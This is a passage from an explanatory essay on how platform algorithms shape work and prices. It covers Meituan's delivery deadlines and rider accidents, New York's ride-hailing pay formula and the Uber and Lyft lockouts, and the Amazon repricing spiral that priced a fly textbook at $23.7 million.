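Renwu linked the shorter deadlines to a sharp rise in accidents and cited police figures. In the first half of 2017, a traffic accident in Shanghai killed or injured a delivery rider about every two days. Chengdu's police reported 196 accidents and 155 casualties in 2018. That September, Guangzhou's police reported 2,000 traffic violations by riders, half of them by Meituan riders. Sun Ping told the magazine that shrinking delivery times must be the most important cause of the accidents.

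Sina Online's *Delivery rider's solution* (2020) reports 117 accidents involving parcel couriers and food riders in Shanghai in 2017, with 9 deaths and 134 injuries. Caixin reports 325 accidents, 5 deaths and 324 injuries in the city for the first half of 2019. These figures suggest that accidents rose more than fivefold on an annual basis, while deaths hardly changed. Police rarely miss a death, so part of the increase in accidents may reflect better recording of minor crashes, but there were too few deaths to be sure.

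These figures can't show that tighter deadlines caused accidents. Without the number of orders or the distance covered, there is no way to tell whether riding became more dangerous or riders just rode more. Counts of violations also rise when police look harder for them. The Shanghai totals include parcel couriers, who don't work to a food app's deadlines, and none of the figures record whether the rider was running late. Riders' own accounts are better evidence on cause, because riders say why they ran a light, but they aren't enough to estimate how many crashes a few more minutes would have prevented.

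### The longest of four estimates

The day after the article appeared, Meituan apologized and promised riders eight more minutes per order. It also promised longer delivery times and smaller penalties in dangerous weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes. Critics accused Ele.me of passing its responsibility on to customers.

A year later, Meituan explained how it calculated the deadline. According to Caixin's *Meituan Offers Glimpse Into How Takeout Delivery Times Are Set* (2021), the software produces four estimates and uses the longest:

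deadline = max(model, city, stages, distance).

A machine-learning model produces the first estimate from the details of the order and local supply and demand. Meituan calls the other three "protection times". One reflects the city's geography and traffic. Another adds up the usual time for each stage, such as cooking, riding to the restaurant and riding to the customer. The last depends mainly on distance.

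Using the longest estimate protects riders when one of the four is far too low. Suppose a lawful delivery takes 36 minutes and the estimates are 29, 33, 34 and 31. The rider gets 34 minutes, 5 more than the model alone would allow but still 2 too few. If the distance estimate assumed a lawful speed and came to 37, the rider would have enough time, however low the other three were. A single estimate that doesn't depend on past riding could therefore stop the loop.

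Caixin's description of Meituan's method does not show whether any of the four estimates is independent in this way. The estimate by stages uses typical times, and if those come from riders who ran red lights, it has the same fault as the model. All four estimates could be too short, including the longest.

Meituan was also working on allowing extra delivery time for holidays, storms and slow restaurants, and on showing customers a range of arrival times. Caixin noted that it was unclear whether these changes would fix the routes that sent riders against the traffic.

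### From a "moderate algorithm" to a speed limit

In its explanation, Meituan mentioned guidance that seven government agencies had issued on July 26, 2021. According to Sheehan and Du, the first provision told platforms to assign and assess deliveries using a "moderate algorithm" that balanced several factors and relaxed the time limits, instead of the "strictest algorithm". The guidance also covered minimum earnings and insurance.

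A month later, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published a draft regulation on recommendation algorithms. Most of it concerned news, social media and shopping, but one provision required platforms to protect the pay, rest and other interests of the workers they dispatch. The wording was vague. The most concrete result was that Meituan and Ele.me had to describe their algorithms in a public registry. In their entries, Meituan repeats that it uses the longest of four estimates, and Ele.me promises not to use the minimum delivery time. An employee at one of the companies confirmed to Sheehan and Du that changing the delivery algorithms had become a top engineering priority.

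A "moderate" deadline is hard to enforce because the guidance gives no number of minutes. If "moderate" means a middling time from the records, it also offers riders little protection, because the rider may have been rushing on that trip too.

Later rules were more specific. *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), a May letter from the Shanghai regulator, describes two of them. A Shanghai trade association's code from 2023 sets a minimum of 30 minutes for deliveries within 3 kilometres and 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5. Under a voluntary national standard from December 2025, platforms should assume that electric bikes average no more than 15 kilometres an hour. The regulator adds that no national or local law sets delivery times.

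The speed limit addresses the loop directly because the travel time it sets doesn't depend on how fast earlier riders went. At 15 kilometres an hour, 3 kilometres always takes 12 minutes. Removing illegal trips from the data is less reliable because the platform has to detect them first. But the standard covers only time on the road, so a platform could still allow too little time for waiting at kitchens, getting past guards and taking lifts, and riders would speed to make up the difference.

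Shanghai's major platforms now allow riders at least 30 minutes for short deliveries when assessing them. That is less than the 38 minutes Jin had for 3 kilometres in 2018, which Renwu presented as a sign of how tight deadlines had become. The minimum prevents further cuts in Shanghai, but it is about the same as the limits riders were complaining about in 2019.

### Points in place of fines

Platforms could also reduce the penalties riders face for late deliveries. In *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商*, Zhao (赵, 2026) gives Meituan's account of how it ended its fines. In 2022 Meituan began replacing the fines with a star rating for full-time riders. In December 2024 it started a trial in Quanzhou, Fujian province, in which crowdsourced riders lost points for late orders and gained points for punctual ones. In early 2025 it developed this into a points card modelled on the system for driving licences.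 Riders whose score falls too low must take training or stop receiving orders for a time.

By August 2025 the Quanzhou trial had grown to 22 cities, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late* (2025), and Meituan promised to end fines for late deliveries everywhere by the end of the year. Reports differ slightly on when it did so. *美团推进算法治理优化* (Yun Fei 云飞, 2026) dates national coverage to 2025, while *Delivery platform reforms prioritize riders' safety over speed* (Ji, 2026) puts the end of the penalties in early 2026.

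On November 26, 2026, the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the official national union body, announced that 18 large platform companies had signed agreements on labour rules and algorithms. The agreements cover more than 25 million workers in freight, ride-hailing, delivery and parcel services. Under them, Meituan and Taobao Flash, the new name for Ele.me, have abolished fines for late delivery. The federation and three other bodies had issued guidelines for the talks in March and held 68 meetings to collect workers' views. Riders had little choice about who represented them, because police had detained delivery workers who tried to organize strikes independently, as Sheehan and Du report.

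In *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了*, Lu and Chen (陆 and 陈, 2026) describe Taobao Flash's rules for crowdsourced riders. A rider starts with 70 points and gains more for trouble-free deliveries. A rider with more than 75 points earns an extra reward. A rider loses at most 2 points for a late order.

This penalty is usually milder for most riders. Under the old rule, a rider who delivered an order late lost 3.25 yuan of a 6.5-yuan fee. Now a rider with 90 points loses nothing immediately. But a threshold can make a single late order expensive, just as Uber's bonus for 30 trips made one extra trip valuable. If the reward were 50 yuan a week (an invented figure), a rider could drop from 76 points to 74 after one late order and lose all of it, about 15 times the old fine. Riders would then face less pressure on average but more near the threshold.

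Points may also affect how many orders a rider gets. Qin (秦, 2026), in *壹快评｜为平台取消超时罚款叫好*, welcomes the end of fines and reassures customers that deliveries won't slow down, because the new schemes still tie punctuality to rewards and priority in dispatch. This link is also the main reason to doubt that the pressure on riders has gone, since losing access to orders can cost a rider more than half a fee. Xu Saiya (许, 2026), in *取消超时扣款折射治理温度*, warns that riders will remain under invisible pressure unless platforms publish how they deduct points and when a low score starts to reduce orders.

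Shanghai's regulator describes Meituan's system differently in its *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026). It says Meituan scores riders on activity, service, contribution and safety, and that dispatch depends mainly on the safety score. Riders with low safety scores get fewer orders or must take training, and those with high scores get priority. This would reward careful riding, but the safety score also includes a rider's "service performance", and the letter does not specify whether that covers lateness.

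A safety score can discourage riders from reporting accidents. The Shanghai regulator's *对市十六届人大四次会议第1220号代表建议的答复* (2026) responds to a city legislator's proposal that platforms count insurance claims in riders' ratings and tie the number of orders to those ratings. Such a rule would give an injured rider a reason not to file a claim, and the platform's safety record could then improve while the rider went without compensation. The regulator replies that Meituan's safety score already takes accidents into account. This may give riders a similar reason not to report minor ones.

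The agreements also have to apply to the companies that manage riders. Meituan and Ele.me began outsourcing this work in 2017, and Qin worries that local stations will keep making the same deductions under another name. The union federation plans further talks in individual cities to extend the agreements to branches and contractors.

Customers also put pressure on riders. In the Shanghai survey, 46.4 percent of residents said they chase late orders, and more than a quarter said they would leave a bad review after some delay. Ending fines without changing the promised time leaves this pressure in place. Giving customers a range of arrival times may reduce it, since a delivery at the end of the range would no longer be late.

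### Extra time at red lights

Until recently, Meituan estimated how long riders spent at traffic lights and added an average wait to the time allowed for each delivery. Riders received this allowance whether or not they stopped, so running a 60-second light still saved them 60 seconds.

On August 13, 2026, Meituan, Taobao Flash and JD, a newer competitor in food delivery, announced a system that adds a rider's actual waiting time at red lights to the delivery deadline. According to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), Meituan's app combines live data from the traffic authorities with the rider's position, direction and route to show a countdown to the green light. Because the wait is added to the deadline, running the light no longer helps a rider meet it.

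Trials began in Suzhou on July 31 and in parts of Beijing on August 13, and Wuxi and Qingdao followed within days. Meituan expected to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year. Li Yipeng, a rider in Suzhou, said riders could now see how much time they had gained and would no longer have to run red lights.

The timer removes the deadline as a reason to run a red light, but riders are still paid by the order. A rider who waits 45 seconds at each of 40 lights a day loses half an hour, and a longer deadline doesn't make up for the income from orders missed in that time. Meituan has also experimented with paying riders to wait. According to Yun Fei, it gave out nearly 1.28 million rewards for waiting at lights in 2025, totaling 70 million yuan, or about 55 yuan each. The timer doesn't address riding against traffic between lights.

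### How much safer are riders?

*算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (甬派, 2026), an article from the Ningbo news service Yongpai, reports that after some trial cities ended fines for late deliveries, the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8 percent, while the complaint rate fell by 12 percent. The article credits calmer riders who could concentrate on service.

The Yongpai article attributes the figures only to "data" and gives no company, city, period or method. It lists four other news outlets as sources but doesn't indicate which of them supplied the numbers. According to Zhao, Meituan said that customers' experience and riders' interests had been broadly steady during the trials. This statement is compatible with the figures but includes no numbers.

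The 0.8 percent increase in late orders could be relative or in percentage points. If 3 percent of orders were late before the trial, a relative rise of 0.8 percent would bring the rate to 3.02 percent. A rise of 0.8 percentage points would bring it to 3.8 percent, or about 27 percent more late orders. The fall in complaints could also have other causes, since platforms were lengthening some deadlines and showing customers wider arrival windows over the same period. The figures make it plausible that ending fines did not seriously harm the service, but they don't prove it. They also measure customers' experience and don't include accidents.

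Riders' accounts are encouraging but few. One rider, Luo Jiankang, told reporters that red lights no longer caused panic. Another, Huang Lixiang, who was usually on time, noticed little direct effect but wanted 5 to 10 more minutes per delivery. Li Xincang, who leads more than 110 Meituan riders in Beijing, told Ji that the system used to assign up to 12 orders at once and now assigns at most six or seven, with more reasonable deadlines. If Li is right, the lighter load may matter as much as the end of fines, because a rider with 12 orders who loses a few minutes on the first can be late for all the rest.

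Independent research has linked deadlines to risky riding, but there is weaker evidence for any particular solution. *Occupational injuries and health risks among food delivery riders in China* (Xu, Ru and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 47 sources published up to March 2026. In one of them, a survey in Hangzhou, riders took risks even though they thought a crash was likely, largely because of income pressure and strict time limits. Another survey, in Guangzhou, found a median working week of 63 hours, which suggests that fatigue also contributes to accidents. But most of the studies surveyed riders only once and relied on their own reports. Xu and colleagues found little research that followed riders over time or tested a change in the rules.

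Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From algorithmic efficiency to cascading health burdens*, analysed 10,103 comments by riders on a Chinese social media platform and interviewed 32 riders. Time pressure was the most common subject, but riders largely accepted it as routine. Penalties and poor health protection drew the strongest negative reactions. Ending fines could therefore make riders much less angry without changing how fast they ride. Riders who post comments may differ from those who don't, and the study did not measure accidents.

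Neither of these works compares accident rates before and after a platform ended its fines. Such a comparison would be possible because Meituan introduced the points system in stages, starting with Quanzhou in December 2024, reaching 22 cities by August 2025 and adding others later. Researchers could compare accidents per million orders in cities that switched early and late, provided they allowed for other new rules. The platforms hold the order counts, and Shanghai's police already analyse riders' accidents and violations and use the results to warn the platforms.

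## New York's driver pay formula and the Uber and Lyft lockouts

Meituan set its own deadlines for riders, but in New York City a public regulator, the Taxi and Limousine Commission, wrote the formula for the minimum that Uber and Lyft must pay drivers for each trip. One number in the formula depended on how busy drivers were. In 2024 the companies raised that number by keeping drivers from logging in, which helped them avoid a higher minimum.

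The city had found that 85 percent of ride-hailing drivers earned less than the minimum wage, according to *Uber and Lyft found a loophole in a driver pay law*, a New York Times article reprinted in West Hawaii Today. Drivers are independent contractors, so the minimum wage did not cover them. The commission wanted them to earn the equivalent for all their working time, including time spent waiting for requests and driving to pickups.

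### Paying for the time between trips

Uber and Lyft pay by the trip, so the formula adds the cost of empty time to each trip. *Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces* (2022) gives the original version, which took effect in February 2019:

minimum pay = ($0.631 × miles + $0.287 × minutes) / utilization rate.

New York's pay formula counts only the miles and minutes when a passenger is in the car. The rate per minute comes to $17.22 an hour, which is the city's $15 minimum wage plus an allowance for benefits that contractors don't get. The rate per mile covers the car, fuel and insurance. The utilization rate here is based on drivers' time, not their mileage.

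The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Notice of Promulgation* (2025) explains the division with an example. If drivers log two million hours and carry passengers for one million of them, the utilization rate is 50 percent. A trip worth $20 at the per-mile and per-minute rates then pays 20 / 0.5 = $40, because the pay for each hour with a passenger also has to cover an hour without one.

By dividing by the utilization rate, the commission also wanted to discourage companies from taking on too many drivers, which would lower the rate and make each trip cost them more. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), an early analysis of the policy, called the formula "ingenious" because it encouraged companies to raise drivers' pay by keeping them busy. James Parrott and Michael Reich, the economists who evaluated the policy for the city in 2018, expected companies to limit the entry of new drivers, line up a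 driver's next ride before the current one ended and promote shared rides.

At first the companies limited entry. Uber stopped accepting new drivers in the city on April 1, 2019, and Lyft soon followed, according to a news story reproduced in TechYes' *Uber lyft not accepting new drivers nyc rules supply demand*. But the commission, citing Vice's *The Lockout*, says they also locked out existing drivers that year. It says they later kept adding drivers without enough trips to keep them busy. Shared rides fell by about 95 percent after February 2019, though the pandemic probably accounts for part of that.

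### The 53 percent threshold

The original formula used each company's own utilization rate. By 2024 the commission was setting a single rate for both companies. Each January it calculated the industry's actual rate for the previous calendar year. If that was at least 53 percent, the formula divided by 58 percent for the next year. If it was below 53 percent, then starting March 1 the formula divided by the actual rate.

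The table shows the result for a trip worth $20 before the division. The last column assumes drivers are as busy in the new year as in the old one.

| Actual rate last year | Rate in the formula | Minimum pay | Share of the hourly target that drivers receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 58% | $34.48 | 100% |
| 53% | 58% | $34.48 | 91% |
| 52.9% | 52.9% | $37.81 | 100% |
| 51% | 51% | $39.22 | 100% |

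A fall from 53 to 52.9 percent would therefore have raised minimum pay by 58/52.9 − 1, or about 9.6 percent. If the formula had followed the actual rate, the same fall would have raised minimum pay by 0.2 percent. Companies that fell below 53 percent would owe drivers more the following year but would not break any rule, although press accounts often describe 53 percent as a level the industry had to meet.

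The threshold reduced drivers' pay even when nobody gamed it. When drivers actually had passengers 53 percent of the time, the formula calculated their pay as if the rate were 58 percent, so they earned 9 percent less than the target. According to City Limits, the New York Taxi Workers Alliance, a drivers' union, says a 2023 change to the formula cost drivers an average of $5,000 a year.

The industry was also very close to the threshold. The commission calculates that the actual rate was 53.3 percent from May 2023 to April 2024, the last 12 months before the lockouts.

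### Taking idle time off the record

During a lockout, a driver who tries to start work in the app cannot go online. The utilization rate counts only logged-in time, so it excludes the driver's wait.

Suppose drivers log 10,000 hours and carry passengers for 5,200 of them, a rate of 52 percent. If the companies lock out idle drivers for 189 hours, the rate rises to 5,200 / 9,811, or 53 percent, without any additional trips. The companies avoid an 11.5 percent increase in the next year's minimum pay by removing less than 2 percent of logged-in time.

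Lockouts that start later in the year have to remove more logged-in time each month. The Taxi Workers Alliance estimated that utilization averaged 51 percent in the first part of 2024. If that rate held through May, companies would have had to remove about 6.5 percent of logged-in time over the remaining seven months to raise the annual rate to 53 percent.

Whether this undermines the commission's goal depends on what drivers do while they are locked out of the app. If they go home, there really are fewer idle drivers, but if they stay in their cars and keep trying to log in, they are effectively still working without pay.

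*How Uber and Lyft Used a Loophole to Deny NYC Drivers Millions* (Lung, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a Bloomberg investigation, describes a morning in August when the driver Mohamed Mohamed was on the road for five hours. Uber locked him out for three of them and Lyft for all five. Uber's app showed the message "TLC rules force us to limit access" and suggested trying a busier area, which encouraged an unpaid driver to keep driving. If Mohamed had passengers for 66 of his 120 minutes online (an invented figure), the official utilization rate would be 55 percent, compared with 22 percent over the whole five hours.

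Uber and Lyft took New York drivers offline to make them look busy and keep their pay from rising. Drivers at Reagan National Airport had gone offline themselves, hoping to raise their pay by making cars look scarce.

### Why Lyft followed Uber

Uber began the lockouts in May 2024. By late June Lyft was threatening to do the same, and some drivers said their wages had fallen by as much as half, according to Bloomberg Law's *Uber Locks Out New York Drivers Mid-Shift to Lower Minimum Pay* (2024). The city had contributed to the surplus of drivers by lifting its cap on vehicle licenses for electric cars in the fall of 2023. More than 7,500 of them joined the fleet before a lawsuit halted new applications. Lyft told the commission that demand for rides had also declined.

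The formula used one rate for the whole industry, so each company's costs depended on the other's drivers. Uber told City Limits that it was meeting the 53 percent level by itself but had to exceed it to make up for Lyft.

In a hypothetical market, Uber's drivers log 700 hours and carry passengers for 378 of them, a rate of 54 percent. Lyft's drivers log 300 hours and carry passengers for 144, a rate of 48 percent. The combined rate is 52.2 percent. Uber can raise it to 53 percent by locking out idle drivers for about 15 hours, which brings its own rate to 55.2 percent. But if those drivers spend the 15 hours waiting on Lyft's app, Lyft's rate drops to 45.7 percent and the combined rate stays at 52.2 percent. Uber's lockouts raise the combined rate only to the extent that locked-out drivers don't log in to another app.

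Lyft, meanwhile, has more idle drivers than before and a stronger reason to lock them out. The commission calls this a "race to the bottom". Lyft says it started lockouts only after Uber did.

On July 31, 2024, Mayor Eric Adams announced an agreement with both companies. Uber would phase out lockouts by early September, provided that Lyft kept its utilization at 50 percent or more for the year. Lyft would "minimize" its lockouts, and both companies would pause hiring new drivers. The Taxi Workers Alliance called the agreement a corporate giveaway, and its lawyers alleged that the deal allowed the companies to collude. In January 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission began investigating whether Uber and Lyft were illegally coordinating to limit drivers' pay.

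The day after Uber's deadline, several drivers sent Khafagy screenshots of new lockouts (*Uber Still Locks Drivers Out Of The App Despite NYC Deal*, 2024). Uber said it had removed the restrictions, but the commission said it knew of reports that some drivers still couldn't log in. Uber's lockouts ended that month, while Lyft's continued into December.

### Bloomberg's 7,300 screenshots

At first both companies said they locked drivers out only when demand was low. Only the company and the driver know when a lockout happens, so Bloomberg asked drivers for evidence. GIJN's *Using WhatsApp to Crowdsource Data on Ride Hailing Companies’ Labor Lockouts*, written by one of the reporters for a network of investigative journalists, explains the method. The team built a WhatsApp tipline, tested it with members of the Taxi Workers Alliance and advertised it online and in a parking lot near JFK airport.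 Over three weeks from mid-August, nearly 900 drivers, about 1 percent of those registered, sent more than 7,300 screenshots. Reporters discarded screenshots that did not show a lockout or whose date and time they couldn't confirm. They also interviewed 119 drivers.

Lockouts occurred at almost every hour of every day. On 109 occasions, Uber locked out drivers during time slots when it had guaranteed them access. The team also recorded prices at 83 addresses every ten minutes and found more than 430 lockouts near areas with surge pricing.

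The drivers were volunteers, so the screenshots can't show how often lockouts affected a typical driver. The screenshots are good evidence against the claim that lockouts happened only at quiet times, because they include a few hundred counterexamples. They are weaker evidence that lockouts raised fares. Surge prices rose after nearly half of the lockouts near surge areas, but these prices fluctuate all day, and some would have risen anyway. Lyft estimated that its customers were waiting about two minutes longer per trip.

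Bloomberg also applied different utilization rates to six months of past trips and estimated that the lockouts could save the companies tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars. Uber and Lyft replied that the model was too simple, because higher fares would drive some riders away. A rough calculation supports the order of magnitude. A 9.6 percent increase on a trip with minimum pay of $20 is $1.92, and the companies provided about 21 million trips in December 2024, according to the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *February 2026 For-Hire Vehicle License Review* (2026). If they paid exactly the minimum and lost no riders, the increase would cost them about $485 million a year at that volume. The city's comptroller, Brad Lander, who had sponsored the pay law, put the possible loss to drivers at over $1 billion a year in the NYC Comptroller's *Comptroller Lander & Taxi Workers Alliance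 Demand an End* (2024). A loss that large would be about $4 a trip, which would require a larger fall in utilization or more expensive trips.

Amadou Diallo, a driver who used to make up to $350 on a weekend day before expenses, was making less than $200 and had moved in with roommates. Two of the drivers Bloomberg interviewed mentioned contemplating suicide. The Independent Drivers Guild, another drivers' organization, surveyed more than 5,000 drivers, and 67 percent reported losing $5,000 or more between late May and early December.

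Uber, by contrast, said that the average driver earned more, spent more time online and completed more trips during the lockouts than a year earlier. It also cited city data showing that full-time drivers' pay was higher in every month from May to October than in the same month of 2023. Both accounts could be true. Drivers who stayed online had less competition for trips, and the commission had raised the minimum pay rate by 3.49 percent for inflation. Drivers who had lost income had more reason to answer the Guild's survey. And if the city counts drivers as full-time by their logged-in hours, the drivers hurt most by the lockouts may have dropped out of the average.

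### Did the rule force the lockouts?

An Uber spokesperson told Bloomberg, "We agree that lockouts are horrible," but said that under the rule the company had to either restrict access when demand was low or remove drivers altogether. Lyft said it used lockouts nowhere else and called them a direct result of the city's pay system. A spokesperson for the commission replied, "It's a choice they are making." Reich, who had helped design the formula, called the lockouts an effort to "game the formula". Uber answered that it was increasing utilization, "just as his paper called for".

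A serious economic argument supports the companies' position. *Minimum Earnings Regulation and the Stability of Marketplaces* describes a feedback loop in which low utilization raises the minimum, higher pay attracts more drivers and higher fares put off riders. Utilization then falls further, and the minimum rises again. Using central estimates from earlier research, the paper calculates that New York could sustain an increase in drivers' net earnings of at most about 3 percent, compared with the 21 percent the commission had aimed for. Even the smaller increase would raise fares by 64 percent, reduce demand by 32 percent and put 9 percent more drivers on the road. The paper concludes that companies may have to limit when drivers can log in. *Regulating Ride-Sourcing Markets* (2025) likewise treats lockouts as the usual way for platforms to limit what they owe under a minimum-pay rule.

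The 3 percent result assumes that anyone can become a driver at any time, but New York capped vehicle licenses for most of this period. The paper also leaves out the time drivers spend driving to pickups. Lander, who is not a neutral source, says the law raised pay significantly without significantly increasing fares or waits. The commission says it has heard similar warnings for almost seven years and has not seen enough evidence that they came true.

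Even if the companies had to limit the number of drivers, they could have done so without locking drivers out in the middle of a shift. Uber says it began a waiting list for new drivers in January 2024, and Lyft says it had stopped accepting them in 2023, but by then there were already too many drivers. The companies could still have paid the higher minimum, though they might have passed the cost on to riders.

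The commission shares some of the blame for the threshold. In comments published in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Proposed Rules* (2025), Uber says that the commission's staff predicted in October 2022 that platforms would limit drivers' access to stay above 53 percent. If that is right, the commission adopted the rule knowing how companies might get around it. Uber's claim that Parrott and Reich also anticipated lockouts is less convincing, because the passage the commission quotes from their report suggests limiting new drivers and managing trips better, and does not mention logging off drivers already at work.

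### The 2025 repair

The commission voted unanimously for new rules on June 25, 2025 (amNewYork, 2025), and the pay changes took effect on August 1. The rates in the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay Rates* imply that the formula still divided by 58 percent until then. A 7.5-mile, 30-minute trip paid at least $28.76 that spring. If the commission had used the union's estimate of 51 percent, the minimum would have been $32.70. Nobody knows exactly what the 2024 rate would have been without the lockouts, so it is uncertain how much of that difference the lockouts cost drivers.

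The most important change is that the utilization rate no longer updates automatically. The formula now divides the payment for minutes by 53.3 percent, the actual rate in the year before the lockouts. Removing idle drivers from this year's records therefore doesn't lower next year's pay. The commission will publish utilization figures and can change the rate only through a formal process with public comment.

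A fixed rate can become outdated as utilization changes. If drivers' actual utilization fell to 48 percent, the payment for minutes would cover only 48/53.3, or 90 percent, of the target. If it rose to 58 percent, the companies would pay 9 percent more than the target. A fixed rate also weakens one of the original formula's main attractions, the incentive for companies to keep drivers busy, because an extra idle driver costs them nothing unless the commission later revises the rate.

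Uber objected that the commission had picked the 12-month period after the fact and could pick any period it liked next time. By June, however, an Uber spokesperson quoted in Transport Topics' *NYC Sets Smaller Driver Pay Raise After Uber, Lyft Resistance* welcomed the end of automatic updates, saying they had "created perverse incentives".

The formula now divides the payment for miles by its own rate, 68.5 percent, which is the share of drivers' logged-in mileage driven with a passenger. This rate is higher than the one for time because a driver waiting in a parked car adds minutes but no miles. The old formula divided both payments by the time rate, so it paid for more empty miles than drivers covered. Correcting this reduced the pay for some trips, even though the commission also raised its estimate of drivers' expenses.

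| Rates in force | Per mile | Per minute | 7.5 miles in 30 minutes | 15 miles in 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March to July 2025 | $1.414 | $0.605 | $28.76 | $39.36 |
| From August 2025 | $1.241 | $0.659 | $29.08 | $38.39 |
| From March 2026 | $1.283 | $0.681 | $30.05 | $39.68 |

The commission describes the change as a 5 percent increase over 2024. Most of that came from the inflation adjustment in March 2025. In August the shorter trip gained only about 1 percent, and trips averaging more than about 19 miles an hour paid less than in July. One driver complained in a comment on the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Minimum Pay Rule Amendment* that the rate per mile had fallen by 12 percent. That figure is correct, but the rate per minute rose by 9 percent, more than twice as much as the driver thought.

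Two further rules deal with lockouts. A company must give a driver 72 hours' notice before restricting access on a given day. This lets drivers plan, but companies can still lock them out on slow days. Uber warned that demand might surge on a day when it had already told drivers they would be locked out. One public commenter on the NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission's *Driver Pay High Volume For Hire Vehicles* (2025) feared that companies would use the notices to shut out particular drivers.

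Once a driver has logged in, the company must also keep the app open to that driver for 16 hours. The period resets after the driver has been offline for eight hours. The commission chose 16 hours because most drivers work less than 12 hours a day but often take a long break between the morning and evening rush. This rule prevents lockouts in the middle of a shift and the sudden flow of drivers from one app to the other that they cause.

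Uber argued that drivers could now game the formula themselves by staying logged in without intending to take trips, which would lower utilization and eventually raise pay. But one driver among some 81,000 would hardly affect the average and would share any gain with all the others. Companies may also suspend drivers without notice for refusing too many trips. That exception also covers other breaches of company rules, so a company could abuse it to remove drivers it doesn't need.

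Each violation carries a $500 fine, so locking out 10,000 drivers without notice would cost $5 million if the commission fined every case. To help the commission find violations, companies must now report why a driver became unavailable, including when the reason was "supply management".

### New York since August 2025

When the rules came out, Uber said it expected no more lockouts and would keep its waiting list. The commission's February 2026 review refers to lockouts in the past tense but reports neither violations nor a current utilization rate, so it is hard to tell whether 53.3 percent still fits.

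Other figures in the review suggest that drivers are busier. Uber and Lyft trips rose by 4.9 percent between December 2024 and December 2025, while the number of licensed for-hire vehicles fell by about 2 percent. Riders waited an average of 5.4 minutes in January 2026, up from 4.8 a year before. If drivers are busier, the fixed rate now benefits them. But the number of licensed cars doesn't measure how many hours drivers are logged in.

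Drivers' median gross earnings were between about $1,100 and $1,400 a week from February 2025 to January 2026. The NYC Taxi and Limousine Commission calls this consistent with levels since 2021, with a modest recent rise. If the commission has not adjusted those figures for inflation, the earnings are worth less than they were in 2021. The mile and minute rates still rise with inflation each year. The commission's *Minimum High-Volume For-Hire Driver Pay Rates to Increase 3.36%* (2026) announced the latest increase, which took effect on March 1.

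The companies can also reduce the number of drivers by permanently closing drivers' accounts. The city passed a separate law to stop them from doing this without formal notice or an investigation. In June 2026 both companies sued, arguing that the law would force them to keep drivers who endanger the public, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Lyft, Uber sue New York City to block driver retention law* (2026). *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC's new driver deactivation protections* (Stephens, 2026) reports that they had blocked the law by late July. Unions have asked a federal appeals court to lift the block, according to Law360's *Unions Urge 2nd Circ. To Back Reviving Uber, Lyft Driver Law*.

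## Repricing software among sellers on Amazon

Each independent seller on Amazon can choose its own pricing formula, usually based mainly on what other sellers charge. A program called a repricer tracks those prices and adjusts the seller's own, often many times a day. Repricers generally apply their formulas exactly, but the resulting prices can be absurd, or they can look reasonable and still be too high.

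### Why undercutting pays

Amazon puts all the offers for a product on one page, and most shoppers don't compare them. They click "Add to Cart" or "Buy Now" in the Buy Box, a framed part of the page that Amazon gives to one seller at a time. One repricing company has estimated that about 83 percent of purchases go through the Buy Box. Amazon does not publish its method for choosing the seller, but a low price counts heavily.

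Suppose two sellers each pay $14 for a toaster and charge $20. A hundred people a day buy it, all through the Buy Box, which Amazon divides equally between the sellers. Each earns 50 × $6 = $300 a day. If one drops its price to $19.98 and gets the box all day, it earns 100 × $5.98 = $598. The rival can reply with $19.96. If they keep taking turns, with one cut every four minutes, the price reaches $14 after 300 cuts, or 20 hours, and neither earns anything.

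Repricing software lets sellers respond to rivals' price changes with almost no effort. When an offer changes, Amazon notifies the repricing company within seconds, and the company's software applies the seller's rule and sends back a new price. The seller typically sets how far to undercut the cheapest rival, and a minimum and maximum price. Large retailers also use such rules. In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2021) studied hourly prices at five major online retailers and found that those with the fastest price changes appeared to base them on rivals' prices.

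Shoppers want a low price, but the Buy Box mostly rewards a price lower than the others on the page. An offer of $20 beats one of $21 even if both sellers could make money at $15. Relative price is a good proxy for a low price as long as sellers keep trying to undercut one another and at least one of them considers something other than its rivals' prices.

### A textbook for $23.7 million

In 2011 a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy a copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook from 1992, on Amazon. As Eisen recounts in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones from $1,730,045.91. By the next day both new copies cost nearly $2.8 million.

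Eisen followed the prices and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price just below that of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to a fixed multiple of profnath's:

profnath = 0.9983 × bordeebook

bordeebook = 1.270589 × profnath.

A full cycle therefore multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.268429, an increase of 26.8 percent. If B is bordeebook's price at the start, its price after n cycles is

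B × 1.268429ⁿ.

The prices Eisen recorded fit this formula closely. When profnath was asking $1,730,045.91, bordeebook's price was about $2,198,177. For two cycles later, the formula gives $3,536,674, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57. Eight more cycles give about $23,698,700, within $50 of the April 18 peak of $23,698,655.93. Rounding in the two multipliers can explain the differences.

The same thing happens with any pair of multipliers whose product is above 1, because each cycle adds a percentage to a price that the last cycle has already raised. If the product is below 1, prices fall towards zero, and if it is exactly 1, they stay the same. Since profnath undercut by only 0.17 percent, a markup of 0.18 percent by bordeebook would have made prices climb slowly. Neither formula included the cost of the book, the number of buyers or the used copies on the same page, so nothing in them could stop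 the increase.

Both rules make sense separately. The first makes profnath's new copy the cheapest. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and was relying on its many good ratings to attract a buyer. If so, it would have had to buy profnath's copy to fill an order, so it needed a margin. Each rule set its seller's price exactly as intended relative to the other's, but the purpose of both was presumably to sell a book.

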